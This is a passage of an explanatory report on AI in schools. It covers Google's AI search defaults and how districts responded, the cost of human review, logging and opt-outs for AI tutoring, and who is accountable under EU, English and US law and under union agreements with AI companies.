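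Both cities then found that they could not switch off everything they wanted to. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear above many search results, with no way to turn them off. Kerr (2024), in *Google's AI Overview has no opt-out. That's making some people unhappy*, notes that DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, did let users opt out of its AI. She interviewed a doctor who has to take online tests that allow internet searches but forbid AI. Schools now face much the same difficulty.

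In August 2026, Google opened the Gemini tab in Google Classroom to pupils of all ages. It's FOSS reported in *Schools That Say No to Google's AI Will Be Saying Goodbye* that the tab was on by default in schools that already let students use Gemini and stayed off elsewhere. Common Sense Media complained in *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* that no parent, administrator or pupil could turn off the AI inside Google Search. Its testers had also given Google's AI search features 180 homework assignments, all of which the AI completed.

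On 3 November, Google announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for school pupils' accounts until an administrator turned them on. The change is due to begin early in 2027. Schools would then have to opt in to these services rather than opt out.

Jiang (2026) reports in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* that administrators would not be able to turn on traditional search without AI summaries. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told reporters that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that a school that wanted AI off could leave Search off.

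| What a district might want for its pupils | What Google has said it will offer |
|---|---|
| Search with AI, but no Gemini chatbot | Yes, because administrators can turn on each service separately |
| AI that coaches pupils through homework instead of answering | Yes, through a mode called Guided Learning |
| Different settings for different grades | Yes |
| Search without any AI | No |
| No Google AI at all | Yes, but pupils lose Google Search on their school accounts |

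Headlines saying that Google would cut off schools that ban AI are therefore accurate for a district that wants no AI anywhere, but they leave out the options in between. A district could keep Search and refuse the chatbot. Pupils could also use another company's search engine.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* reproduces a clarification from later that day, in which Google described the change as "more choice, not less". Google said that schools had asked for services to be off by default, and that Guided Learning would stop pupils from getting quick answers to schoolwork. These are improvements on the August rollout, but according to Jiang, Google did not explain in the statement why it couldn't offer Search without AI.

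Tracy Pizzo, a Google employee until 2022, suggested in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that Google may have had a legal motive for not letting schools turn off AI Overviews. Online publishers had sued Google over the summaries, and their case depended on showing that AI Overviews were a separate product from Search. Pizzo said an off switch for schools would be evidence that the two can be separated. Google did not answer questions about the theory. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not fully convinced but did not rule it out.

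At a 13 November meeting, Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez called Google's announcement an effort to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from the district's student devices. The district called this a temporary suspension and probably used another company's software, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. The district's chief information officer said it could change its default search engine "literally overnight".

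Fairfax County in Virginia has been testing its own browser extension, which hides the summaries. The extension doesn't switch the feature off, so Google still receives the search and may still generate the text. That matters little to a teacher who wants pupils to read the sources themselves, but a family worried about data gains almost nothing from the extension.

Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media told Jiang that some smaller districts may not have the staff to build such tools. Pupils there would have to accept the AI or lose Google Search and some practice in finding and checking sources. They could get much of that practice with a different search engine, but teachers would have to rework lessons that rely on Google.

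More than 540 Google employees and contractors signed a petition for a version of Search without generative AI for schools, according to Black Enterprise's *Google Faces Backlash Over AI Restrictions In Schools* (2026). On 1 December, 39 Democratic members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google. Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026) names Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal as leaders of the effort. They also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to demand that pupils have access to Search without AI.

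Their legal argument concerns tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to make customers take another. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort to 'Strong-Arm Schools'* reports that the members think this may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They also asked the FTC to look into unfair practices and data privacy. The letter does not oblige either agency to open an investigation.

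The publishers' case matters to schools because a tying claim normally requires two separate products. In September, federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed a lawsuit by Penske Media because the company had not shown that Search and AI Overviews were separate, according to UA.News. That finding leaves open whether another plaintiff could show it. A school, for example, might point out that districts search with the summaries hidden and still find the results useful.

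The letter's educational evidence is weaker than its legal question. The members cite a survey of 27,000 students as a sign that AI harms lasting learning, because AI users had higher grades but far lower test scores than their classmates. But weaker students may use AI more often, which a survey can't easily rule out.

### What blanket refusals can cost pupils

In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, former Google executive Jaime Casap argues that fear of AI is depriving children of useful support. His example is Amira, software that listens to young children read aloud and flags signs of difficulty. New Mexico initially required districts to use it from kindergarten to second grade. Parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque objected, and districts across the state can now opt out.

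Casap cites state figures showing that Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the previous computer-based test. He says the lower figure matches national estimates and that the old test often mislabelled children whose first language wasn't English. Fewer flags would leave specialists more time for the children who need them.

The figures suggest the old test was poor, but they don't show that Amira is accurate. Software that picked one child in six at random would also flag 16.7%. To judge Amira's accuracy, New Mexico would need to know how many of the flagged children have dyslexia, and how many of the unflagged children do. Casap himself accepts that speech recognition can misjudge children with accents or speech differences.

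Amira is also not the kind of tool that New York and Los Angeles restricted. Casap acknowledges that both policies target generative tools such as chatbots, but he worries that the public will miss the distinction. Arturo Romo, a Los Angeles art teacher who forbids AI-generated images in his own class, expressed a similar concern to CBS News, saying that fear could make schools "reactionary" and lead to poor decisions.

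The average pupil probably loses little by going a year without a student-facing AI tutor. The gains in Khanmigo's trial were small, and the practice exercises alone might explain them. A pupil who has nobody else to ask could lose more, as could one who relies on AI to translate or simplify a text. A ban on student-facing tools can still allow software for human tutors, such as Tutor CoPilot.

Other districts have moved toward adopting chatbots. Miami-Dade, the country's third-largest district, blocked them in 2023 but has since begun offering Gemini to about 100,000 high-school students, according to UA.News.

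Los Alamos and Santa Fe, New Mexico, paused the reading screener because parents were concerned that the company was using children's voice recordings to train its products. A contract that kept the recordings out of training, with outside checks that the company complied, might have met many of the parents' objections and let their children keep taking the test. Parents who did not want software to assess a five-year-old at all would still need a teacher to listen to the child read.

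## What review, logging and opt-outs cost in money and time

Review, logging and opt-outs all take staff time, which somebody has to pay for. If parents refuse the software, for example, a teacher who listens to their child read isn't teaching the rest of the class during that time. The most detailed costing is in an appendix to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, which estimates the price of a tutoring session with and without LearnLM's drafts.

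### The price of one supervised session

The trial couldn't provide this estimate because tutors switched between writing their own messages and approving LearnLM's within the same hour. The LearnLM Team therefore ran a simulation afterwards, in which six tutors tutored as usual and six others played pupils. The pupils opened a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute. The team then counted the open chats and priced the tutor's time at £35.29 an hour, the average rate for online tutors in the UK.

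| | Tutor alone | Tutor approving LearnLM's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 60 ÷ 3.9 × 2.3 = 35.4 | 60 ÷ 5.1 × 3.5 = 41.2 |
| Tutor's time per session | £35.29 ÷ 35.4 = £0.997 | £35.29 ÷ 41.2 = £0.857 |
| Model fees per session | None | £0.0037 |
| Total per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervised sessions took longer, but tutors could run more of them at once, so each cost 13.6% less. That works out at 87 seconds of a tutor's time per session instead of 102. With about eight drafts in a session, the tutor has 11 seconds per draft to read the pupil's message, check the draft and fix it if necessary.

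The reviewer accounts for more than 99% of the cost. The stated model fee of $0.005 a session may be slightly too low, since the token counts and prices in the appendix give about $0.008, but the difference barely changes the total. A cheaper model wouldn't make reviewed tutoring noticeably cheaper either. Faster reviewing would, but a tutor who has less than 11 seconds per draft will probably miss more errors.

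The LearnLM Team calls the estimate indicative, and the saving would disappear if tutors could supervise only three chats at once instead of 3.5. The simulation also measured the number of chats at the point where a tutor could no longer cope, which is probably more than anyone could sustain all afternoon. This applies to both kinds of session, so it may affect the comparison between them less than it affects their prices.

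The estimate also assumes that pupils keep every tutor fully busy. At the simulated rates, the 971 tutoring sessions the researchers analysed would have taken one tutor about 26 hours, but a team was on call during class hours every day for seven weeks. The time tutors spend waiting for someone to make a mistake also costs money, so the true cost per session was almost certainly higher.

### Four options for one school

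A school with 1,000 pupils who each have two short tutoring sessions a week for 36 weeks would run 72,000 sessions a year. The figures below illustrate the yearly cost for such a school, based on the simulated rates and not on a quotation from any supplier.

| Option | Cost per year | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors without AI | About £71,800 | Nobody checks the tutors' own mistakes |
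| A tutor approves every AI message | About £62,000 | A hurried tutor approves a bad draft |
| AI alone, with staff reading 5% of sessions afterwards | About £6,600 | Staff never read 95% of sessions, and find problems in the rest too late to stop them |
| AI alone | About £270 | Errors surface only if a pupil, a parent or a test reveals them |

The third option includes £6,400 for reading 3,600 sessions at three minutes each, on top of the model fees.

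Approving every message costs about £61,700 more than using the AI alone. The sessions would contain about 576,000 drafts. At the trial's rates, tutors would change about 147,000 of them, including corrections to around 800 factual errors. The extra cost works out at 42p per changed draft, or £77 per factual error. Most of the tutors' changes concerned pacing, clarity or tone. These matter because a pupil who gives up in frustration doesn't learn much, even from an accurate tutor, but a school that cares only about factual errors might find the review expensive.

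Reading a 5% sample of sessions is much cheaper, but it is better for finding repeated problems than single events. If a faulty question misleads 45 pupils in separate sessions, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If the AI gives one pupil dangerous advice, the sample has only a 5% chance of including that session, so the school would still need automatic flags for emergencies.

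Reading the flagged messages also adds to the cost. The looser setting in the earlier example required 42 hours of reading a week for 100,000 messages, so checking the flags from this school's 16,000 weekly messages would take nearly seven hours a week. That would cost about £8,500 over the year, more than reading the sample. The stricter setting would cost about £850 but miss more of the serious messages.

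A school could also combine the options by approving every message for the first two weeks and then reading only a sample. The first two weeks would cost about £3,400 and show staff how the assistant behaves with their pupils. The school could return to full approval whenever the supplier changes the model.

### When model fees stop being negligible

LearnLM's fees were low because the model was small and the sessions were short. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors in preparing 2,383 adults for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Average model fees for a one-hour session ranged from $0.067 for Gemma 4 31B to $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, five minutes with GPT-5.5 Pro would cost about $1.80, more than the reviewer's time in a LearnLM session.

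More expensive models didn't clearly produce more learning. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a similar average gain to GPT-5.5 Pro at about a twentieth of the cost. Even Gemma's gains were statistically equivalent to those of human tutors, at 918 times lower cost per percentage point gained. The 918 figure compares model fees with a published human rate of $75 an hour and leaves out the cost of having someone check the AI. The study measured only immediate gains, and Handshake AI, the company behind the study, funded it.

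More complicated software raises fees as well. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a university tutor that calls a model four times for each question. Three specialised agents work in parallel, and a fourth combines their answers. Each question costs about 0.4 cents, so eight questions in each of the 72,000 sessions would cost about $2,200, which is still small compared with the reviewer's pay.

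One cheap check is to let learners dispute an answer. Northcutt and colleagues gave students a button for this, and with GPT-5.4 mini, students disputed about 11% of the answers to the quantitative practice problems they had attempted. The disputed answers weren't confirmed errors, so someone would still have to review them. Students also have no reason to dispute a wrong explanation if they believe it.

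### Tutor CoPilot's $20

Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to a human tutor, looks much cheaper. Wang and colleagues paid $1,419.66 in model fees for 429 tutors over two months, or $3.31 per tutor. At that rate, a year would cost about $20 per tutor.

The $20 price doesn't include the tutor's pay. In the example school, the suggestions would add perhaps £150 for ten tutors to the £71,800 bill for human tutoring. LearnLM's drafts would instead cut that bill by nearly £10,000 if the simulated rates held. The $20 also reflects light use, since tutors probably opened the tool in fewer than a third of sessions.

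It also leaves out training, in which tutors worked through slides of real tutoring situations and then practised in pairs. Training everyone took two to three weeks. At the UK rate, one hour of a tutor's time costs more than two years of fees. Wang and colleagues compare the tool with coaching programmes for teachers, which cost at least $4,800 per teacher a year. The tool is therefore a promising way to improve inexperienced tutors, but they still have to be paid.

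### Keeping logs is cheap, using them is not

The LearnLM figures also allow a rough estimate of storage. Each request to the model contained about 1,650 tokens (short pieces of text, averaging roughly four characters) and each draft about 200. An eight-turn session would take up around 60 kilobytes, even if the log saved the whole prompt every time. The school's 72,000 sessions would take up about 4.3 gigabytes a year, less than a cheap memory stick can hold.

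The next table uses invented but modest workloads and prices all staff time at £35.29 an hour.

| Task | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the text | 2p per gigabyte a month | About £1 |
| Checking who has opened conversations | Half an hour a week | About £640 |
| Answering requests for pupils' records | 20 requests, 3.6 hours each | About £2,500 |
| Reading a 5% sample | Three minutes per session | About £6,400 |

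Answering a request for records takes so long because each pupil has 72 conversations a year, and staff may need to read them all and remove anything they reveal about other children. Deleting conversations sooner would save the school a good deal of work, but would barely reduce storage costs. Summaries could speed up reading, but only about two-thirds of the summaries in the Colleague AI pilot were fully accurate.

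Zero data retention saves the company very little storage, but the customer has to build and maintain its own secure logging system, which could easily cost more than everything in the table.

### What a second path costs

Opt-outs are affordable if the school already employs human tutors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pupils decline the AI and get the same number of sessions with a human tutor. Those 3,600 sessions would cost about £3,600. In a school where tutors approve every AI message, the same sessions would have cost £3,100 anyway, so the opt-out adds about £500. The tutors write their own messages to these pupils, as they did in half of the trial.

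In a school that uses the AI alone, nearly all of the £3,600 is an additional cost, about 14 times the model fees for the other 950 pupils. It could rise to £8,300 if so few pupils needed the tutor that their chats never overlapped, and higher if the tutor spent time waiting.

The more a school saves by cutting staff, the more expensive each opt-out looks. A worksheet of hints would cost almost nothing, so a school may be tempted to offer that instead, even though hints helped pupils much less in the trial. The school could avoid this by setting aside money for human tutoring before asking families to choose. It could also share a tutor with other schools, so that a few pupils at each would provide enough work for one person.

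### Waiting for an answer

Approval also takes up learners' time. LearnLM's supervised sessions lasted 72 seconds longer on average, or about 9 seconds for each of the eight turns. Some of the extra time came from LearnLM's questions, because it often asked another one where a human tutor would have moved on. The appendix doesn't separate this time from the time learners spent waiting for approval.

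Some of the delay comes from the model. In tests by Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, the median wait on a standard service rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 seconds with 40 users at once. A priority service kept the median wait at 4 seconds or less for 1.8 times the price. A school that uses prior approval would gain less from this upgrade, since each draft still has to wait until a tutor is free to approve it.

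Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides assert that students who wait ten seconds in a lab session will stop asking questions, but they didn't test this. Northcutt and colleagues found that students sent fewer messages to slower AI tutors, in a study where the tutors took between 1.9 and 31 seconds to reply. In the quantitative sessions, faster replies were correlated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more practice with larger gains, though the study doesn't establish that speed caused any of this. The same chain of correlations wasn't statistically significant in the verbal sessions. The delays also came from models, and pupils might be more patient if they knew a person was reading.

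Employers also pay trainees while they wait. At £15 an hour, an extra 72 seconds costs 30p, more than twice the 14p that LearnLM's drafts saved per session. If trainees learn more in the longer session, the extra cost may be worth it. Otherwise, human tutoring would be cheaper for the employer.

A forum avoids most of this problem, since students don't expect an immediate reply. The instructor in the study by Qiao and colleagues said the assistant saved a lot of time on questions whose answers were in the assignment handouts. But choosing the right background material was often slow because the search returned too much, and when a draft was poor, the instructor had to go back to the search results. The study didn't measure how much time was saved or lost.

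### Interruptions and unused controls

Review can also interrupt teaching, which minutes of reading don't measure. The LearnLM tutors had no other job during the lesson, whereas a class teacher who receives an alert has to stop helping one pupil to check on another. Gaggle sent the Lawrence district roughly 28 alerts a week, most of them non-issues. Staff who keep opening pointless alerts may start to leave them until the end of the day. A school can look for this alert fatigue by recording how long each alert stays unopened and checking whether that time grows over the term.

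An organisation can pay for human review and still send out most AI output unchanged. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments that 117 teachers could edit before students received them. Teachers accepted about 80% unchanged. About half the teachers never edited a comment, and around a tenth edited more than two-thirds of theirs.

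These rates don't show how carefully the teachers read. The comments they edited tended to be longer, and they usually shortened them, so an assistant that wrote shorter comments might save teachers editing time.

FeedbackWriter improved teaching assistants' comments but didn't make their grading any faster. A university that bought such a tool to cut staff hours wouldn't save any, though its students would be better off.

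Controls can go unused too. The forum instructor's searches for background material made up 34% of all commands, but only about 16% of commands put any of that material into a draft. Administrators have more choices to make. A school that sets five features for each of seven year groups has 35 decisions, and an update may reopen some of them. An administrator with only an hour will probably accept most of the defaults. Suppliers could help by offering a few sensible profiles, such as "under 13, tutor approval on", and by listing what has changed since the administrator last looked.

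### Who pays, and who goes without

FutureEd's *Research Notes* reports that LearnLM is priced per student and that the subscription includes the supervising tutors. Districts still pay for the tutors' labour, because the supplier has to pay them and will recover the money through the subscription. The claim in *Research Notes* that this arrangement eliminates the cost of human labour for districts is therefore true only of their own payrolls. The supplier also earns more if each tutor supervises more chats, and the school may never find out how many that is. A contract could set a maximum number of chats per tutor and require the supplier to report how many planted errors its tutors catch.

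In the example school, approving every message costs £62 per pupil a year, reading a sample costs £6.60, and the AI alone costs 27p. A school with little money will easily afford the AI but struggle to pay for human review. This is an inference from the costs, since none of these studies compares rich and poor schools.

Oversight also costs small institutions more per pupil. If checking contracts, adjusting settings and testing alerts takes 40 hours a year, it costs £1.40 per pupil in a school of 1,000 and £14 in a school of 100. The AI itself costs the same per student at any size when the supplier charges by use. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides estimate that the standard service costs $39 per student per semester, on the extreme assumption that each student asks 10,000 questions. Reserved computing capacity costs less per student at large universities. If it runs all the time, it costs $236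 per student with 16,000 students and $1,890 with 40.

Tutor CoPilot may help places that can't recruit experienced tutors, because the lowest-rated tutors gained most from it. Sharing reviewers between schools would also help, because a larger pool would spend less of its time waiting for pupils. The LearnLM tutors, for example, worked remotely for five schools. But a government or charity that wants poorer schools to have reviewed tutoring will need to pay for the tutors' hours, because free access to the model would cover less than half a percent of the cost.

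## Who is accountable: developers, platforms, institutions and educators

Even a school that pays for human review may find that nobody will answer for a mistake. The supplier blames the tutor who approved the message, the tutor blames the number of chats on the screen, and the school blames the supplier. They may be arguing about different things, because "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four questions:

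- Who must build the safeguard?
- Who must operate it?
- Who must explain a failure?
- Who must pay for harm?

The developer, for example, builds a self-harm alert, and the school makes sure somebody reads it. If the alert arrives six hours late, the developer may be the only one able to explain why. If a child comes to harm, the school's insurer may be the one that pays.

The table divides the building, operating and explaining according to who is in a position to do each job.

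| Party | Review | Logs | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Publishes known weaknesses and gives warning before changing the model | Identifies which version of the model answered | Keeps excluded data out of training |
| Product developer | Builds the approval screen, filters and alerts, and chooses safe defaults | Saves drafts, prompt versions and reviewers' changes | Builds the off switch and a version that works without memory |
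| Platform provider | Delivers alerts to the right accounts | Lets administrators search and export | Keeps a school's settings when it adds features |
| Institution | Appoints reviewers, limits their workload and tests them | Decides how long to keep records and who may read them | Tells families, records refusals and pays for an alternative |
| Educator | Reads, corrects and passes on concerns | Notes the reason for overriding the software | Gives equivalent work and doesn't penalise a refusal |

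The table omits payment because it depends on contracts and local law. It also omits learners and parents because, although they can report mistakes, a safeguard that relies on a 12-year-old noticing the problem is weak.

### Providers and deployers in EU law

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that grade or place students. It will also require the provider, usually the product developer, to test the system and write instructions for using it. The deployer, usually the school or university, will have to follow those instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

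Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the deployer to explain the AI's role. If a university rejects a student after an AI assessment, the student would ask the university for an explanation, but the university may understand the system only as well as the developer's instructions allow.

Under Article 25, an institution also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use. A college that instructs a general chatbot to score entrance essays could take on a developer's duties without realizing it. The original developer would normally have to help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

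The Act lets authorities fine companies but gives injured learners no compensation. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a developer can be liable if a defect causes injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, even if the developer was not careless. A student who loses a university place because of a wrong grade would need another legal route.

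### The supplier's duty in England

England's Department for Education accepts that some of its standards apply further up the supply chain, for instance to the model developer, but it makes the supplier that works directly with the school responsible for assuring that they are met. A tutoring company therefore can't answer a school's question about its filters by referring the school to a developer such as Google.

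This suits schools, which usually have no contract with the model developer. It is harder on a small tutoring company, which may know little more than the school about how a large developer tested its model. The standards also call for a risk assessment for every product and a formal complaints process that resolves safety problems quickly. But they are guidance, so a school that wants to enforce them has to put them in its contract.

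Staff still have their own safeguarding duties. The Department for Education's *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education* reminds them to follow the statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, for any safeguarding concern, whether or not it involves AI. A teacher who reads a worrying chat must therefore act on it even if the supplier's system has already sent an alert.

### Edmodo and the duty to get consent

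US law divides responsibility by subject. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) puts duties on schools that receive federal money. A school can share pupils' records with a company acting as a "school official" if the school keeps direct control over how the company uses them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue to enforce FERPA's privacy provisions. COPPA, the children's privacy law, puts duties on companies, and the FTC and state authorities enforce it.

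Edmodo, an online classroom platform, tried to pass its COPPA duties to schools. The company estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used it in 2020. According to the FTC, its terms made teachers and schools "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. The clause was at the bottom of the second page of a document that teachers didn't have to open. The document offered teachers a sample permission slip for parents, but the link to it was missing.

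In May 2023, the FTC announced an order against Edmodo and warned that education companies "cannot outsource compliance responsibilities to schools". A company that relies on a school's consent must tell the school what data it collects and use the data only for education. Edmodo had not told schools what it collected, and it had used children's data for advertising. The FTC also alleged that relying on schools to obtain consent in this way was an unfair trade practice, its first such claim about a company's dealings with schools.

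The order required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built with data collected without proper consent, a serious sanction for an AI company because a model can be worth far more than the data. The $6 million penalty was less effective. The FTC suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay, and the company had already closed its US service. The money would have gone to the government, so the case did more to establish who must obtain consent than to compensate families.

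### How a district adopts the union's standard

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft is meant to fill gaps in these laws through contracts. A district can ask for the protections at any time and can change the wording, as long as they remain at least as strong.

Accounts differ on what happens to a district that does nothing. *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Brad Smith said the protections would take effect for every Microsoft district on 1 November, whether or not it acted. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's text applies the principles to customers who have "opted in". Both could be true if Microsoft changed its practices everywhere but gave a legal claim only to districts that add the terms. A district that wants to rely on the protections should get them in writing.

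Anthropic joined the agreement on 10 November. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the terms apply to the company's existing agreements with districts. They cover fewer products than Microsoft's terms do. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) reports that they apply only to Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for pupils, and wouldn't necessarily apply to products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic's terms might therefore not protect a pupil whose maths tutor runs on Claude. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI and had no agreement with Google or Meta.

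### What happens after a breach

A district that has adopted the terms can end its contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix. It can also seek damages, but the amount depends on the rest of its contract. When Mother Jones asked what would happen if Microsoft didn't comply, Smith said the remedies in each district's contract "can vary."

Anthropic's standard terms for schools, the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, generally limit each side's liability to $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Claude for Teachers is free for at least its first year. If these terms govern a free account, a district could prove a breach and recover only $100. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees they receive, but a pupil's losses don't depend on what the school paid.

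The Academy has a separate procedure if Microsoft breaks the agreement. The two sides first discuss a remedy, then senior representatives try to settle any disagreement. The Academy can't remove Microsoft from the standard over an unfinished repair if the company is working on it diligently. In urgent cases, such as an illegal disclosure of data, the Academy or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop it. If the Academy removes the company, districts that have already adopted the terms keep them.

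Microsoft also promises to defend the Academy and the union if a district or user sues them over its educational products, and to pay any damages. It makes no such promise to districts in the agreement. If a family sued both the union and the district, Microsoft would cover the union, but the district would have similar protection only if its own contract provided it.

### What the agreement leaves out

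The agreement covers only products "primarily designed and marketed" for education, so it excludes search, communication and cloud software as well as general-purpose office assistants. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same exclusion. A pupil could use a covered reading coach and a general writing assistant on the same day, with different protections and no obvious way to tell them apart.

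Two public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, are also exempt from Microsoft's limits on tracking and biometric data because they have to analyse a pupil's speech to give feedback. The company can also use data about how people use its products to improve those products, once it has removed anything that identifies the users. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research showing that AI can sometimes identify people from such data by combining small details, though none of those studies used student records.

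Families can't enforce some of the promises made to them. Microsoft had to publish a plain-language guide to its AI products within 90 days, by 6 December. Keierleber reports that it did so on 2 December. If the guide had left out an important default setting, only the Academy could have complained under the agreement, because the clause bars everyone else from relying on it. The same restriction applies to an independent study of how well the products work for different groups of pupils, although those pupils have the most interest in the results.

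The remaining promises become part of a contract between the company and the district. Parents aren't parties to it, so they will usually have to persuade the district to act.

### The duties that return to schools

The agreement states that it places no obligations on districts, but other clauses list things they "must" do. A district must obtain any parental consent the law requires and switch off memory features that its retention rules don't cover. Families' questions also go through the school. The Academy's own checklist has 25 steps to complete before any live data enters a product, and a district that wanted to be as careful would need someone with time to work through them.

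The consent clause looks a little like Edmodo's, but Microsoft has to explain what data it handles and can't use it for advertising. A school can therefore make an informed decision, which the FTC alleged Edmodo's customers could not. However, a contract can't release Microsoft from its own duties under COPPA.

Anthropic's terms also leave the customer to judge whether an answer suits its purpose and "where human review is appropriate". This is reasonable because Anthropic can't know whether a teacher will use an answer as a quiz question or in a report on a child's disability. But the teacher has no way of knowing how often the model gets such reports wrong unless Anthropic publishes the error rate.

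Individual teachers can take on duties without realising it. The terms require the customer to guarantee that it has authority under FERPA to share pupils' data. Sparks reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload pupils' work might still break FERPA without their district's approval. A teacher who opens a free account and pastes in pupils' essays probably hasn't checked with the district.

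Public school districts get somewhat better terms. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), state law can exempt a district from defending Anthropic against certain claims or from settling disputes through private arbitration. During a current order, material changes to the terms also require the district's written agreement.

### Critics and signatories

Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said the Microsoft agreement had "real teeth" and, according to the AFT, that technology companies need to take responsibility for the products they sell to schools. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, welcomed the power to end contracts and seek damages. Smith told Gioino that transparency was the best medicine, which assumes that someone has time to read what Microsoft publishes.

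Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, praised the unions but said the deal "places an unfair burden on schools". In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, he calls for laws that state attorneys general and families could enforce in court. Families could then sue even if their district never adopted the standard. However, lawsuits are slow, and it is difficult to prove how much a year of poor explanations harmed a child. Small suppliers might also leave the market rather than risk being sued.

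The two sides are closer than this suggests. Weingarten wants the protections in law, and Mulgrew told Education Week that the federal government would ideally step in. The disagreement is over whether a contract is a useful start or lets legislators and companies put off something better. The contract already helps with data use, because a district can enforce a clear ban on training. It helps much less with the quality of supervision, because "appropriate human oversight" leaves so much for the school to decide.

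### When a supplier collapses

A contract also depends on the vendor being able to fulfil it. In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to tell pupils and parents about grades and attendance and direct pupils to learning materials. A start-up called AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. By June, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff because of its finances, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had left. The district, which had already paid about $3 million, took the chatbot offline.

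A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, told the news site The 74 that the chatbot had unnecessarily shared pupils' personal information with outside companies and processed some of it abroad, against district policy. By the time the district had to look into this, most of the people who could have explained how the software handled data no longer worked for the company.

AllHere went into bankruptcy later that year. In November, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with defrauding investors by inflating the company's revenue and list of customers. The alleged fraud concerned investors, not pupils, but it shows how little a district may know about a supplier's finances. If a supplier goes bankrupt, a district is unlikely to recover much of any damages it is owed, and its right to export records is of little use if nobody is left to run the export.

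The district still had to look after its pupils and answer the public's questions. A young company may fail, and a school can reduce its risk by paying in stages, exporting its logs every month, and deciding in advance who will take over if the alerts stop. It could also ask a supplier for proof of insurance. A school can take these precautions without understanding the AI.

### Who is best placed to prevent harm

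One view is that developers should carry most of the responsibility because they know the system. They can compare thousands of conversations, far more than a teacher sees from one class, and correct a faulty prompt for every school at once. They can also spread the cost of testing and insurance across their customers. But developers don't know each pupil's circumstances, such as a father's death last week. If they had to answer for every bad outcome, they might also remove useful features or send so many alerts that schools stopped reading them.

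Institutions choose the product and its settings, hire the reviewers, and already have a legal duty to look after their learners. They can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for wrong advice from its website chatbot. But a school often has less choice than an airline. New York and Los Angeles couldn't get Google Search without AI, and a district with 900 pupils has little power to set terms for Microsoft or test a language model itself.

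Educators know the learner best. A teacher who hears a pupil joke every day is more likely than a classifier to recognise a real threat. But teachers rarely decide how sensitive the classifier should be, what the prompt contains or how many chats they have to supervise.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control, and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a confusing situation they had rarely practised.

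A tutor who approves an AI's messages could easily end up in this position. In the LearnLM simulation, a tutor working at full capacity had about 11 seconds for each draft. If a wrong answer gets through, the interaction log will record the tutor who approved it but probably not the manager who decided four chats at once was reasonable. A fairer log would also record how many chats were open and whether the software showed the tutor any warning.

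Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. A tutor with one chat open who approves forty drafts without reading them has failed at the job. Reviewers may also become less careful if they never have to answer for anything. Before blaming a reviewer, an institution could ask whether they had the information to see the problem, enough time to act and the authority to stop the message. If any of these was missing, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the work.

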